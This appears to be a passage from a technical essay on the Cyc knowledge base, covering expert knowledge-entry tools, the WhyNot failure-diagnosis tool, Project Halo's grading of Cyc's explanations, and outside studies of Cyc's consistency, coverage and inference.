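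3. In a Concept Refinement Interview, the software asks what else she can say about ribosomes. It can use forms, or an analogy with something similar that is already in Cyc. If Cyc contains the number of membranes around a mitochondrion, it can ask how many a ribosome has.
4. The software checks her statement against Cyc's type constraints. Suppose it has chosen a relation that requires the builder to be an agent, which a ribosome isn't in Cyc. A tool called WFF-Repair then suggests another statement that would make hers acceptable, in this case "Ribosomes are agents".
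5. She agrees, and asks Cyc a question to test what she has added.

(WFF stands for "well-formed formula", a statement that obeys the language's rules.)

An ontologist would probably stop at step 4 and choose a relation that doesn't require an agent. A biologist might take "Ribosomes are agents" as a harmless technicality, since biologists do say that ribosomes carry out tasks. But if Cyc has a rule that agents have goals, it can now conclude that ribosomes have goals. She has understood each English sentence and answered each question sensibly, but she can't foresee this unless she knows Cyc's other assertions about agents.

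The same dialogue would also have advantages over writing CycL. The biologist doesn't have to remember how to spell terms or in what order a relation takes its arguments, and the software can catch some mistakes while she still remembers what she meant. She is also much more likely than most ontologists to know whether ribosomes have membranes. (They don't.)

Cycorp evaluated KRAKEN once a year. Experts worked on molecular biology in the first year, rules for criticising military plans in the second, and terrain analysis in the third. The later tools relied more on pictures. In the second year Cycorp added a program from Northwestern University for sketching battle plans, and in the third year it added digital maps and a tool for diagramming the steps of an analysis. These additions let experts start with something they already knew how to draw, but someone still had to connect each diagram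 to the correct CycL queries.

### What stood between the experts' entries and a working system

Matthews concludes that KRAKEN lets experts enter knowledge "more easily, efficiently and correctly" and that the three evaluations demonstrated its usefulness. This is a contractor's judgement of its own product. The appendix on the third year gives a more mixed picture. It compares what the experts entered with the final system, and the problems it lists include:

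- entries that needed merging by hand
- confusion between types and instances
- diagrams with missing links between their variables
- steps with no query attached
- queries that did not work as written

People easily confuse types with instances because English uses "is a" for both "Stampede Mountain is a mountain" and "a volcano is a mountain". CycL writes the first relation as `isa` and the second as `genls`. Someone who makes a kind of terrain an instance of another kind may then get no answer about a particular hill, because Cyc won't apply facts about the general category to it. Professionals can make this mistake too, as Reed and Lenat appear to have done in a printed assertion about Northern Africa. The experts had to learn a distinction that English doesn't mark clearly, so their difficulty doesn't show that they lacked ability.

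One of Matthews's lessons for people who design such tools is "Avoid Subtle Distinctions". This is good advice for a dialogue with a busy biologist, but it is difficult to follow in Cyc, which has six relations for the meanings of "small wings". If the software hides the distinctions, it has to choose a meaning for the expert, and she may never find out which one. If it asks her to choose, she first has to learn enough ontology to tell the relations apart.

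### When a query fails

An expert whose query fails cannot tell why, just as the company could not tell why its warehouse in Ohio was missing from Cyc's list. The expert may also have used the wrong term. Chalupsky and Russ (2002), in *WhyNot*, describe a tool they made at ISI, one of Cycorp's partners on KRAKEN, to help find the cause. They used it on a version of Cyc with over a million facts and over 35,000 rules. They judged the problem of finding the cause of a failure to be difficult for knowledge engineers and "often unsolvable for non-expert users".

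An ordinary explanation is a proof in readable form, and a failed query has no proof. WhyNot therefore looks for incomplete proofs that would work if something else were true. In one of their examples, a small knowledge base can't determine whether Fred speaks German. It contains the fact that Phil is Fred's parent, a rule that people speak the national language of the country they are citizens of, and a rule that people speak their parents' native language. WhyNot suggests two facts, either of which would lead to a yes:

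| Suggested fact | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Phil was born in Germany | 0.708 |
| Fred is a citizen of Germany | 0.556 |

The score for a rule's conditions is a weighted average:

```
score = (w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wn·sn) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wn)
```

Here s is 1 for a condition known to be true and 0 for an unknown one, and w is the condition's weight. If a condition is known to be false, the tool rejects the proof. The rule about citizenship has three conditions: Fred is a person, Fred is a citizen of Germany, and German is Germany's national language. Two of the three are known, so equal weights would give 0.67. WhyNot gives a lower score, 0.556, because it puts little weight on conditions like being a person and applies a discount each time it uses a rule.

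The higher score means that the knowledge base already contains more of what that argument needs, not that Phil is more likely to have been born in Germany than Fred is to be a German citizen. Chalupsky and Russ say this clearly, and they show several suggestions so that a person can judge between them.

That works well if the expert knows the facts. A biologist who sees "ribosomes contain RNA" as the missing fact can confirm it immediately. If the suggestion concerns an unfamiliar term from the general ontology, she might accept it just because it makes the query succeed. The early version of WhyNot focused on missing facts and had no specific support for finding missing or incorrect rules. It therefore helped experts fill some gaps in coverage, but didn't help with the harder task of predicting what a new rule would change.

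### Comparing experts with professional engineers

A group led by SRI built a competing set of tools, SHAKEN. Its users assembled diagrams from boxes and arrows supplied by a library of general events and entities. To represent a process in a cell, they could choose events and connect them instead of discussing each sentence with the software. Clark, Thompson and colleagues (*Knowledge Entry as the Graphical Assembly of Components*, 2001) wanted experts to be able to add to the knowledge base without a trained engineer as an intermediary.

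SHAKEN included a tool that checked such process descriptions for errors. ISI's *Knowledge Analysis on Process Models* reports that in December 2000, before the tool was added to SHAKEN, it found most of the errors in a set of test descriptions and suggested useful corrections. Biologists with little training tried the whole system in the summer of 2001 and again in January 2002. A diagram shows the order of events in a cell more clearly than a list of CycL assertions does, but the reader still has to know how the inference engine interprets each box and arrow. McDermott raised the same problem about names.

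Schrag, Pool and colleagues (2022) compared subject experts with professional knowledge engineers in *Experimental Evaluation of Subject Matter Expert-Oriented Knowledge Base Authoring Tools*. The experts, who had no background in artificial intelligence and no extensive training in the task, built knowledge bases to the same specification as the engineers. The researchers graded how well each knowledge base answered questions, measured how much existing knowledge its builders had reused, and collected qualitative assessments from several sources. SRI lists the paper under 2022, but the experiment appears to date from the RKF years.

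The researchers concluded that a large knowledge base may be best built by subject-matter experts (SMEs) and engineers working together, "rather than by SMEs forced to work alone". This is sensible because the two groups have complementary strengths, but it suggests, disappointingly, that the tools had not made the engineers unnecessary. The researchers also found the qualitative assessments more useful than the scores for deciding how to improve future systems.

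*Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning* (Pool, Murray and colleagues, 2003) examines rules that experts wrote for criticising military plans. The researchers judged how well the rules performed the task and how well the experts had represented the knowledge, and found strengths and weaknesses in the tools. Both judgements matter because a badly stated rule can pass a test. For example, an officer might write "Any plan that involves a river needs a bridging unit". The rule works on every test plan in which troops cross a river, but it is wrong for a plan that uses the river as a barrier against the enemy. Someone who reads the rule might notice this mistake, which a grader who looks only at the test results will miss.

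Because experts found rules hard to write, ISI (2003) proposed having them describe examples and letting software work out the rules. Examples are easier to supply, but readability would matter more, because the expert would have to check a rule that no person had written. If the officer's examples all involved crossings, for instance, the software could arrive at the same faulty rule about rivers.

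None of these measures of performance, reuse or quality required experts to predict, before running a query, what their entries would change. A prediction test like the one proposed above for ontologists would have taken little work to add. Testing both experts and engineers on the experts' rules would have separated the difficulty of CycL from the difficulty of predicting what any new rule will do in a large knowledge base.

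The mixed team that Schrag and colleagues recommend also makes it harder to say who understands the result. The biologist knows whether ribosomes have membranes, and the engineer knows what the CycL assertion about membranes implies. Neither can check alone that the assertion means what the biologist intended, so they must rely on an English paraphrase that both can read.

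## Could people follow Cyc's explanations?

Most people who want to know why Cyc gave an answer depend on an English translation of its reasoning. Cyc records its reasoning and can translate it, and Cycorp advertises the resulting explanations as transparent. In the early 2000s, three chemistry professors graded some of these explanations.

### What Cyc records about a conclusion

Cycorp's *Glossary* distinguishes two kinds of support for an assertion, and an assertion can have both. An asserted argument records which person or program stated the assertion, and when. A deduction records the other assertions from which Cyc derived it.

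Suppose Cyc has the rule that every inpatient is a patient, and a clerk enters that Ana is an inpatient. If the rule is marked for forward inference, Cyc applies it immediately. It adds "Ana is a patient" with a deduction that points back to the rule and the clerk's entry, making the new assertion a dependent of both. If someone deletes the clerk's entry, the links show that "Ana is a patient" has lost that support. If a nurse had also entered "Ana is a patient" directly, that entry would still support the assertion as an asserted argument.

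Cyc applies rules marked for backward inference only when someone asks a question. When it finds a proof, it keeps in memory the facts, rules and calculations it used, as the justification for the answer.

A reader who keeps asking why will usually reach an assertion that somebody typed in. Cyc records that person's name and the date, which tells the reader whom to ask but isn't a reason to believe the assertion. Where possible, Cyc also links to an outside source, such as the document a fact came from.

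Sometimes an explanation stops earlier, at a specialised module such as the one that looks up locations. Cyc can then record a single support in place of all the underlying justifications, "sometimes numbering in the thousands or millions", which Cycorp says would be impractical or impossible to write out. Cycorp guarantees that some of these supports lead back to assertions alone. This implies that others may also depend on the module's code, which a reader would have to trust.

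If Cyc found arguments on both sides, a reader needs to see both arguments, and the preference that decided between them, to understand why it answered as it did. Panton and colleagues give one such preference, which is that a conclusion from a rule without exceptions beats the opposite conclusion from a default, other things being equal.

### From a proof to English

Panton and colleagues use the question "Can the Earth run a marathon?" Cyc proves that it can't by way of a more general proof that inanimate objects can't run marathons. Here is a simplified proof of the same kind, with invented names:

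```
1. (isa Earth Planet)                                entered
2. (genls Planet InanimateObject)                    entered
3. (isa Earth InanimateObject)                       from 1, 2
4. (implies (isa ?X InanimateObject)
            (not (canDo ?X Running)))                entered
5. (not (canDo Earth Running))                       from 3, 4
6. (genls RunningAMarathon Running)                  entered
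7. (implies (and (genls ?A ?B) (not (canDo ?X ?B)))
            (not (canDo ?X ?A)))                     entered
8. (not (canDo Earth RunningAMarathon))              from 5, 6, 7
```

A literal translation has a sentence for each line:

1. The Earth is a planet.
2. Every planet is an inanimate object.
3. So the Earth is an inanimate object.
4. If something is an inanimate object, it can't run.
5. So the Earth can't run.
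6. Running a marathon is a kind of running.
7. If something can't do an activity, it can't do any particular kind of that activity.
8. So the Earth can't run a marathon.

An editor would probably reduce this to "The Earth can't run a marathon, because it is an inanimate object and inanimate objects can't run."

Cyc produces the sentences from templates attached to its relations. The template behind "Termites typically eat wood" finds a phrase for each argument and makes "eat" agree with the subject, so it also works for pandas and bamboo. In the mid-2000s Cyc had nearly 15,000 relations, so about that many templates could in principle cover millions of assertions.

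The editing is harder to automate. Cycorp staff presented their approach at a 2005 symposium on explanation. Cyc reasons about each proof to determine how best to present it, and users can open the English explanation to see the sources behind it. The software has to identify which steps a particular reader will find obvious. Most adults don't need line 6 or line 7. But a step that looks obvious can be the one that needs checking. In Cyc's argument that no person is a country, the odd step is that countries are artifacts, and an explanation that left out everything about categories would omit it.

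The order of the steps matters too. The edited sentence about the Earth begins with the conclusion, as people often do in conversation, but one of the chemistry professors complained about explanations that started from the answer instead of working toward it.

### Three systems take a chemistry exam

Vulcan, a company founded by Paul Allen, started Project Halo to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about science and explain its answers. In the project's six-month pilot, three teams encoded the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The pages covered the quantities of substances in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium, at the level of the American Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which school students take for university credit.

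SRI led one team, which included Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. Cycorp was the second team, and the third was Ontoprise, a company that built its knowledge base from scratch. Cycorp started with the 6,000 concepts in OpenCyc and added 8,000 from the full Cyc and 1,000 new ones. Many of the 8,000 were for generating explanations.

After four months, Vulcan locked the systems on its own servers and gave the teams 100 new questions. The teams had two weeks to translate these into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor omitted information. So the exam tested reasoning and explanation, but not whether the systems could read English.

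Each professor graded all three systems. Each of the 168 question parts could earn one mark for the answer and another for the explanation. Vulcan and the teams published the results jointly, mostly as bar charts for each professor, so the scores below for correct answers are approximate.

| Part of the exam | Marks for answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 50 | SRI and Ontoprise about 70%, Cycorp just over 50% |
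| Detailed answers, mostly calculations | 80 | Cycorp slightly ahead |
| Free-form answers, mostly without calculations | 38 | SRI clearly ahead |
| Whole exam | 168 | SRI slightly ahead of Ontoprise, and Ontoprise slightly ahead of Cycorp |

Most examiners gave each system over 40 percent for correct answers. That corresponds to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, close to the students' average of 2.82. This was a good result, because Vulcan had deliberately set a test that it thought might be too hard for all three systems.

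The explanations scored lower. No examiner gave any system's explanations more than about 45 percent. All three examiners thought SRI's were the best and found Cycorp's the hardest to understand.

### Why Cycorp's explanations scored lowest

Marks for explanations depend partly on the answers, because a system that gives no answer has nothing to explain, and a wrong answer rarely comes with a convincing argument. But Cycorp's system produced an explanation for every question it answered correctly, and the examiners rarely found mistakes in these explanations. It therefore lost explanation marks on those questions mostly because of how the explanations were written.

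Some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The examiners complained that the systems repeated the same arguments and took a long time to get to the point. Typical comments on Cycorp's output were "not well focused" and "calculations are correct but once again buried". One examiner wrote, about one system's explanations, that no question on the exam needed more than half a page.

Arithmetic caused much of the trouble. Suppose a 0.2 molar solution of an acid has a pH of 3, and the question asks for the acid's equilibrium constant. A chemist might write:

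```
pH = 3, so [H+] = 0.001
For this type of acid, [A-] = [H+] = 0.001
Ka = [H+][A-] / [HA] = 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.000005
```

The chemistry is in the second line and in the formula for Ka. A full proof also justifies every multiplication, division and unit conversion. All these steps are correct, but a reader has to find the two interesting ones among them.

Proofs by elimination also added length. When Cycorp's system couldn't prove that one of the multiple-choice options was right, it tried to prove that the others were wrong. One question asked what sodium azide, the substance in car airbags, decomposes into. A chemist would say that it contains only sodium and nitrogen, so it must produce sodium and nitrogen gas. To eliminate the four other options, a system has to show separately that water, ammonia, oxygen gas and sodium oxide are impossible. (If Cycorp's system couldn't eliminate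 enough options, it gave several letters as its answer and got no marks.)

The other teams avoided much of this by writing explanations by hand. At SRI, an "explanation engineer" attached text to each rule, which the system printed when it began applying the rule and when it finished. The engineer also chose which supporting facts to explain. Ontoprise ran a second round of reasoning over the record of the first, using 138 rules that inserted hand-written sentences. Readers didn't see steps that had no sentence.

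Hand-written text reads better, but someone has to write it for every important rule and revise it when the rule changes. Ontoprise had 138 explanation rules for 345 rules and other axioms used in answering questions. At the same ratio, the version of Cyc with 35,000 rules would need about 14,000 explanation rules. Cycorp's method can describe a new rule as long as its relations have templates. According to the joint analysis, Cycorp's approach might eventually scale better, but its output at the time was "often unintelligible to domain experts".

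The exam was a harsh test in that the examiners followed AP guidelines, which reward a student for setting up a problem in the expected way. A long, repetitive proof can fail that standard and still show a patient reader why the system gave its answer. Cycorp's team thought the examiners valued brevity over correctness and completeness. The examiners also disagreed much more about explanations than about answers, and the teams suggested training future examiners. A better test of traceability would be to plant a false rule in the knowledge base and measure how long readers take to find it from the explanation.

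Still, the test also favoured Cyc, because these readers knew the subject well and Cyc's reasoning was nearly always sound. Readers who don't know the subject, or who have to find a mistake, would probably find such explanations harder to use. Cycorp's team said its later projects had made substantial progress on leaving out unnecessary steps, but Cycorp doesn't appear to have published a second set of independent grades. According to *Project Halo Update*, the next stage of the project produced AURA, a system that lets specialists in physics, chemistry and biology write a knowledge base themselves.

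### A sound calculation with a wrong answer

One of the questions that defeated all three systems shows why a clear explanation may not be enough. Phenol is a very weak acid, with an equilibrium constant of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The question asked for the pH of a very dilute solution, 10⁻⁵ molar, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut gives:

```
[H+] = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸
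pH = 7.4
```

A pH above 7 means the solution is alkaline, which is impossible for an acid in pure water. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions from the water. These usually don't matter, but in this solution they outnumber the ones from the phenol. Including them gives a pH of about 6.97.

Each step of the shortcut follows from the one before, so someone who traced the calculation would find no error unless they already knew when the shortcut applies.

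### When there is no proof to explain

When a query fails, there is no proof to translate. Trained users can open Cycorp's inference browser, which shows the details of any search, successful or not, including which rules it used and which contexts were visible. But a failed search may contain an enormous number of dead ends. WhyNot, a tool that Chalupsky and Russ attached to Cyc, looks for the dead ends that came close to succeeding.

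An inference engine normally abandons an argument as soon as one of its conditions fails. WhyNot still checks the other conditions, because the failed one might be the missing fact. This makes the search much larger. At first, WhyNot often ran out of time before trying every relevant rule, since some of Cyc's relations have hundreds. Chalupsky and Russ therefore made it divide the remaining time equally among the rules. With 300 rules and a three-minute limit, each rule would get 0.6 seconds, plus a share of any time other rules didn't use.

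The tool then ranks the incomplete proofs. In the example of whether Fred speaks German, the published scores fit simple settings. Being a person has a weight of 0.25, other conditions have a weight of 1, and the second rule in a chain reduces a score by a quarter:

```
Fred is a German citizen:     (0.25 × 1 + 0 + 1) / 2.25 = 0.556
Phil's native language:       0.75 × 0.556              = 0.417
Phil is Fred's parent:        (1 + 0.417) / 2           = 0.708
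Susi might be Fred's parent:  (0 + 0.417) / 2           = 0.208
```

The argument about Susi needs two new facts, that she is Fred's parent and that she was born in Germany. WhyNot hides it by default, along with anything else that scores below 0.3. It also rejects the argument that Fred speaks German because he is his own parent, since the knowledge base rules that out.

Every failed query also has a trivial partial proof. For example, Cyc could have answered that Fred speaks German if its knowledge base had contained that assertion. WhyNot treats such a proof as a good explanation only if no rule leads to the conclusion or the conditions of the available rules are too poorly supported.

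Cyc couldn't answer a real query, "Can Anthrax lethally infect animals?" Chalupsky and Russ's tool WhyNot found the fact that anthrax can infect mammals and a rule that whatever infects a type of host also infects its subtypes. To answer the query from these, Cyc would also have needed the assertion that animals are a subtype of mammals.

This is false, and accepting it would make Cyc treat fish as mammals. The mistake was in the query. In ordinary English, "Can anthrax infect animals?" means "Are there animals that anthrax can infect?", and the answer is yes. The query instead treated animals as a type of host, so a yes would also cover every subtype of animal. A microbiologist could easily see that the suggestion was wrong, but to fix the query she would have to notice the difference between the two readings. WhyNot couldn't show her this difference, and Chalupsky and Russ didn't yet know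 how to make it do so reliably.

Their paper doesn't include a trial with users, though they expected to measure the tool's usefulness in the Rapid Knowledge Formation trials. They report using WhyNot successfully on Cyc, and that the anthrax explanation took about 30 seconds the first time and under five seconds after that. The examples show that WhyNot could find relevant parts of Cyc's knowledge base, but not how often it led people to the right repair.

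WhyNot also uses a separate inference engine, PowerLoom, which fetches assertions from Cyc as it needs them. PowerLoom doesn't have Cyc's specialised modules or search settings. A user might add a fact that completes PowerLoom's proof and find that Cyc still can't answer the query.

By 2005, if Cyc found no proof, it could assume plausible missing facts and give a provisional answer. In Fred's case this might be "Fred speaks German, assuming that he is a German citizen". Users could read the explanation in English and confirm or reject each assumption. This is a good use of an explanation, because users judge facts about Fred, whom they may know, instead of the knowledge base.

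### Where length defeats the reader

Some explanations are long only because they repeat nearly the same argument. On the question of whether Fred speaks French, WhyNot found nearly identical arguments for France and Canada and combined them into one about being born in a country whose national language is French. A reader can then check one argument, however many such countries there are.

Outside researchers had tried something similar on Cyc much earlier. *Regularity Document Generation and Cyc* (1995) describes an attempt to use a copy of the knowledge base to generate documents that explain or argue for something. The researchers found that Cyc's designers had restricted its inference to make it fast enough, which left it poorly suited to the long, open-ended arguments the documents needed. They also looked for regular patterns in Cyc's network of concepts, because software can describe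 a regular path through it concisely.

Combining repeated steps doesn't shorten an explanation if the steps are all different. At ten seconds a step, a reader needs about 17 minutes to check a hundred steps, and nearly three hours to check one of the thousand-step arguments that Cycorp advertises.

An explanation can hide most of its statements until the reader asks to see them. Suppose a conclusion rests on five reasons, each resting on five more, and so on for five levels. The whole explanation has 3,905 statements. Someone who doubts one reason can open it, then open the most doubtful of the five reasons under it, and so on, reaching the bottom after reading only 25 statements. This works well for a chemist who suspects an error in Cyc's assertions about electrolytes. It doesn't help much if the error is under a reason that looks fine, because the chemist won't open it. To be sure that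 the whole argument is right, someone still has to read all 3,905 statements.

### What a proof helps people predict

An explanation can help someone predict Cyc's answers to similar questions. A person who has read why the Earth can't run a marathon can be fairly confident that Cyc will give the same answer for the Moon. They should be less confident about a robot with legs. If the rule about inanimate objects is a default, Cyc may have an exception for robots, which wouldn't appear in the proof about the Earth.

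The stored deductions also help people foresee some effects of deleting an assertion, because they link it to the conclusions that may lose their support. But the links don't show which conclusions the assertion was blocking. For example, deleting "Penguins can't fly" could lead Cyc to conclude that penguins fly, and no link would show this beforehand. The links also don't help someone who is adding an assertion, because nothing depends on it yet.

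Cycorp's staff also use test questions to deal with this. Before they write assertions on a topic, they typically list 20 to 50 questions in plain English that Cyc should be able to answer afterwards. They can also save queries as tests and run them after each change to see which of those answers have changed, instead of having to predict it. But the tests cover only questions that somebody thought to save. When the electrician in the clinic example recorded the standby generator, a test would have caught the effect on Tom's vaccination only if someone had saved a question about his appointment.

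## Outside tests of what the knowledge base contains and proves

OpenCyc and ResearchCyc let people outside Cycorp count Cyc's terms, run other software on its assertions, and compare its contents with other sources. Cycorp staff co-wrote some of the resulting studies.

### Translating Cyc for other theorem provers

In 2005 a group that included Cycorp staff translated ResearchCyc into first-order logic so that three general theorem provers (Vampire, SPASS and E) could work on it. The knowledge base had 1,074,484 assertions over 122,658 symbols, and the group translated about 90 percent of it.

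One obstacle to such a translation is that CycL allows general statements about relations. Touching something implies being near it, which CycL records as `(genlPreds touches near)`. A single rule then covers every pair of this kind:

```
(implies (and (genlPreds ?P ?Q) (?P ?X ?Y))
         (?Q ?X ?Y))
```

Here `?P` and `?Q` stand for relations, which first-order logic doesn't allow. A translator can write a separate rule for each pair, such as "if x touches y, then x is near y". Each rule is easy to read, but there may be thousands of them. Alternatively, the translator can treat relations as objects and write `holds(touches, x, y)`. This keeps the single rule, but nearly every assertion uses the relation `holds`, so it is harder for a prover to filter out irrelevant ones.

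Contexts and defaults also need translating into ordinary first-order logic. A context can become a condition, as in "if AnimalFarmMt is visible, pigs can talk". First-order logic has no defaults, so a translation of "dogs normally have four legs" must either list the exceptions or be false.

The group concluded that common-sense knowledge doesn't need higher-order logic, but that reasoning is much more efficient with it. This supports Cycorp's choice of an expressive language. It also means that the time needed to answer a question can vary greatly depending on how the same knowledge is expressed.

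### Searching for contradictions

Theorem provers can also look for contradictions. Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, searched a first-order export of part of OpenCyc. The export was too large for a prover to handle all at once, so their software picked one symbol, collected the assertions that contained it, and added others that helped define the symbols in those assertions. It then ran the theorem prover E on this subset for a short time. If any subset is contradictory, the whole export is too.

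They found two contradictions. One needed seven assertions, including these two, here with simplified punctuation:

```
temporalStuffType(X) → geographicalSubregionTypes(X, X)
geographicalSubregionTypes(X, Y) → temporalStuffType(X)
```

A type of temporal stuff is presumably something like sleep, since any part of a period of sleep is also sleep. The first line would then make sleep a type of geographical region. Schulz and colleagues say the confusion is clearly a mistake in Cyc itself. It may have come from two entries that each looked reasonable. The second line resembles an ordinary type constraint. An ontologist may also have marked the relation as reflexive, meaning that it holds between a thing and itself. Software could then have produced the first line by applying reflexivity to everything the constraint allows.

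The proof of the other contradiction used 20 assertions. Two of them mixed up temporal objects and physical parts. Even with the complete proof, the logicians couldn't tell whether these two caused the contradiction, so they didn't know which assertion to correct.

The knowledge base probably contains far more than two contradictions. The researchers also tried their method on Mizar, a library of formal mathematics, after deliberately removing conditions from over 6,000 of its statements. In 15 rounds of searching and repairing, E found 53 of the faulty statements, and Vampire then found 29 more. Over 3,000 faulty statements remained in the subsets the researchers had tested.

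### Judging whether one sentence follows from another

A consistent knowledge base may still lack the knowledge that a task requires. *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Cox, 2005) examined whether ResearchCyc could help a Stanford program decide if one sentence follows from another. Cox chose 20 pairs where the second sentence did follow but the Stanford program had missed this, and where the missing step was a small piece of common sense.

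For each pair, he worked out what would happen if Stanford's software analyzed the grammar of the sentences, ResearchCyc's lexicon translated their words into concepts, and a search looked for a path between the concepts. The search mainly followed `isa` and `genls` links. ResearchCyc had 234,116 `isa` links and 53,956 `genls` links. If his release was about the size of the release translated into first-order logic, over a quarter of its assertions only placed things in categories.

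The approach worked well for "treat" and "assist" in two sentences about a hospital and injured surfers. Each arrow leads to a more general concept:

```
MedicalTreatmentEvent → ServiceEvent → HelpingAnAgent
```

Most of the other pairs failed, for several reasons:

| What was missing | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The word | ResearchCyc had no entry for "Oscar" or "Academy Award". |
| The right meaning | A "pitcher" was a jug but not a baseball player. |
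| A general enough meaning | "Appoint" covered only the appointment of ambassadors. |
| The word's grammar | "Invade" meant a military invasion, but nothing identified its subject as the invader. |
| A link between concepts | Kidnapping and holding hostages were connected only as crimes. |

Cox also tried a simpler pair, "John bought a car from Paul" and "Paul sold a car to John". ResearchCyc translated the first as a `Buying` event and the second as an `OfferingForSale`, with no clear relationship between them. It could also translate "sell" as `Buying`, but only in sentences without "to". Someone who had read all the entries for "sell" could easily have expected ResearchCyc to infer one sentence from the other.

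Cox concluded that ResearchCyc alone could "almost never" get from one sentence to the other. He chose the examples, and his team used Stanford's language tools after failing to get Cyc's to work, so this isn't a measured success rate. Many of the failures occurred before any reasoning could begin. They show that people had trouble getting from ordinary words to Cyc's knowledge, not that the knowledge was missing. But someone who wants to know what Cyc covers usually has to start from ordinary words too.

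### Fewer rules, more answers

Once a question is in CycL, the engine has to find the relevant rules. In *Automatic Extraction of Efficient Axiom Sets from Large Knowledge Bases* (2013), Sharma and Forbus tested whether a program could answer more questions from ResearchCyc if it ignored most of the rules. Sharma worked at Cycorp and Forbus at Northwestern University.

Their software starts with the relation in a question and works backwards through the rules that could lead to it. It keeps a rule if the knowledge base has many facts that could satisfy the rule's conditions, or if another program is likely to supply such facts. Suppose one rule concludes that two people know each other if they attended the same meeting, and another if they share a dentist. If Cyc has thousands of records of meetings and none of dentists, the software keeps only the first rule. The most successful version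 also limited how many relations the search could move to from each relation.

| Questions | Answered with all rules | Time | Answered with selected rules | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 about people, places and events in ResearchCyc | 60% | 86 hours | 65% | 8 minutes |
| 970 about things the system had read about | 43% | 87 hours | 48% | 4.6 hours |
| 6,100 using relations with many recorded facts | 25% | 107 hours | 51% | 26 hours |

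("All rules" means all the rules of a simple if-then form that could bear on the questions.)

The program answered more questions with fewer rules because it had only 90 seconds per query, and with all the rules it often spent that time on lines of reasoning that led nowhere. The share of questions it answered also fell when Sharma and Forbus let it reason back five steps instead of two, from 67 to 56 percent in the first set and from 34 to 16 percent in the third.

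In logic without defaults, extra rules and longer arguments can never remove a conclusion, so a person would expect them to produce at least as many answers. Here they produced fewer, which is direct evidence that people can't predict such a system's answers from its rules alone.

The results are more encouraging for someone who wants to learn what the system can infer. Before the final pruning, the software had selected 6,417 rules for the first two sets, covering ten kinds of question, such as where an event occurred or who knows a given person. At a minute each, a person could read them in about 107 hours. To gain speed, Sharma and Forbus deliberately gave up the guarantee that nothing relevant was left out, which the SRI researchers could prove for their slices of the upper ontology.

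The rules also depend heavily on a few relations. Half of the 4,864 concepts that Sharma and Forbus analysed were linked to fewer than eight others, while `isa` was linked to 854. When they removed every rule that mentioned one of the most connected 6 percent, the program answered only 27, 17 and 7 percent of the questions in the three sets, mostly by looking up recorded facts. So a newcomer could learn a lot by studying the most connected relations first.

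These percentages are the share of questions for which the program found an answer, correct or not. Some of the questions may have had no answer in the knowledge base. The program was also simple and lacked Cyc's specialised modules, so Cyc's own engine could do better or fail on different questions.

Cycorp's staff have also used past results to guide searches. Sharma and Goolsbey, in *Identifying Useful Inference Paths in Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases by Retrograde Analysis*, stored the paths of successful proofs and pointed out that only a handful of a knowledge base's millions of axioms matter for a given query. Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016), in *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases*, fitted a statistical model to predict which parts of a search would lead to answers, and it improved performance. A person who wanted to know what the engine would try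 first would have to consult such a model as well as the assertions.

### Matching Cyc's terms to Wikipedia

Medelyan and Legg, at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, compared Cyc's concepts with Wikipedia's articles in *Integrating Cyc and Wikipedia* (2008). They began with the 163,317 terms in their copy of ResearchCyc and removed relations, microtheories, project-specific terms, and terms that dealt with language processing or Cyc's internal workings. This left 83,897 terms for common-sense concepts, about half the total, so counts of Cyc's terms can greatly overstate how many everyday things it covers.

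Their software first matched Cyc's terms to encyclopedia articles by name and synonym. If several articles fitted a term, it compared them with the articles for neighbouring concepts in Cyc. It matched 52,690 terms, or 63 percent of the common-sense ones. On a test set of 9,333 matches prepared by one person, 93 percent of the software's matches agreed with that person's. The unmatched terms aren't necessarily mistakes, since an encyclopedia has little reason to include an article about something everyone knows.

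Medelyan and Legg also gave six people 100 random Cyc terms and asked them to find the Wikipedia article, if any, for the same concept. On average, two people agreed on 39.8 percent of the terms. This is one of the few tests in which several people independently interpreted the same Cyc terms, and the result looks very bad for readability.

The figure is probably too low, however. It appears to include only those of the 100 terms that both people matched to the same article, and the average person found an article for only 56. All six agreed that another 22 terms had no article. If those count as agreements, the average rises to at least 62 percent. Some of the remaining disagreements probably arose because Wikipedia can have two suitable articles for one concept. Even so, a reader can't safely assume that others will understand a Cyc term the same way.

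The comparison also showed why people had trouble finding things in Cyc. A search for "Casino" did not find the film `Casino-TheMovie`. Wikipedia had over 154,800 synonyms for 42,279 of the matched terms, and Cyc already had 8,390 of those synonyms.

In *Ontological Quality Control in Large-scale, Applied Ontology Matching*, Legg and Sarjant later matched 54,987 OpenCyc concepts to Wikipedia articles and checked a random sample of 300. They judged 266 correct and 21 wrong, and in the other 13 either the concept or the article was broader. Their software used OpenCyc to test each match. For example, it first matched Cyc's term for a basketball to the article on the sport. That article describes a team sport, which a ball can't be, so the software tried the next candidate, the article on the ball.

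### Adding Wikipedia's knowledge to Cyc

In *“All You Can Eat” Ontology-Building*, Sarjant, Legg and colleagues used similar matches to add about 35,000 new concepts to ResearchCyc automatically. Their software looked for articles whose first sentence placed the subject in a category that Cyc had, as in "Bees are flying insects". Each new concept came with seven assertions on average.

The software also copied the first sentence of each article into Cyc as a comment. About half of the existing Cyc concepts that received a comment had none until then, so readers who looked them up had had to rely on their names and assertions.

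Twenty-two volunteers judged samples of the work. A majority considered 88 percent of the new concepts correctly placed, but all the raters considered only 57 percent correctly placed. They had more trouble judging whether the software had correctly classed each new concept as an individual or a collection. A majority approved 68 percent of these decisions, and all the raters approved 29 percent. The subject experts who used KRAKEN had struggled with the same distinction.

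Cyc rejected about 4,300 of the new assertions, or 3 percent, and Sarjant and colleagues judged that 96 percent of the rejections were right. One rejected assertion classified Callum Roberts, a researcher, as an instance of research. This is good evidence that Cyc's consistency checks work on material its builders had never seen.

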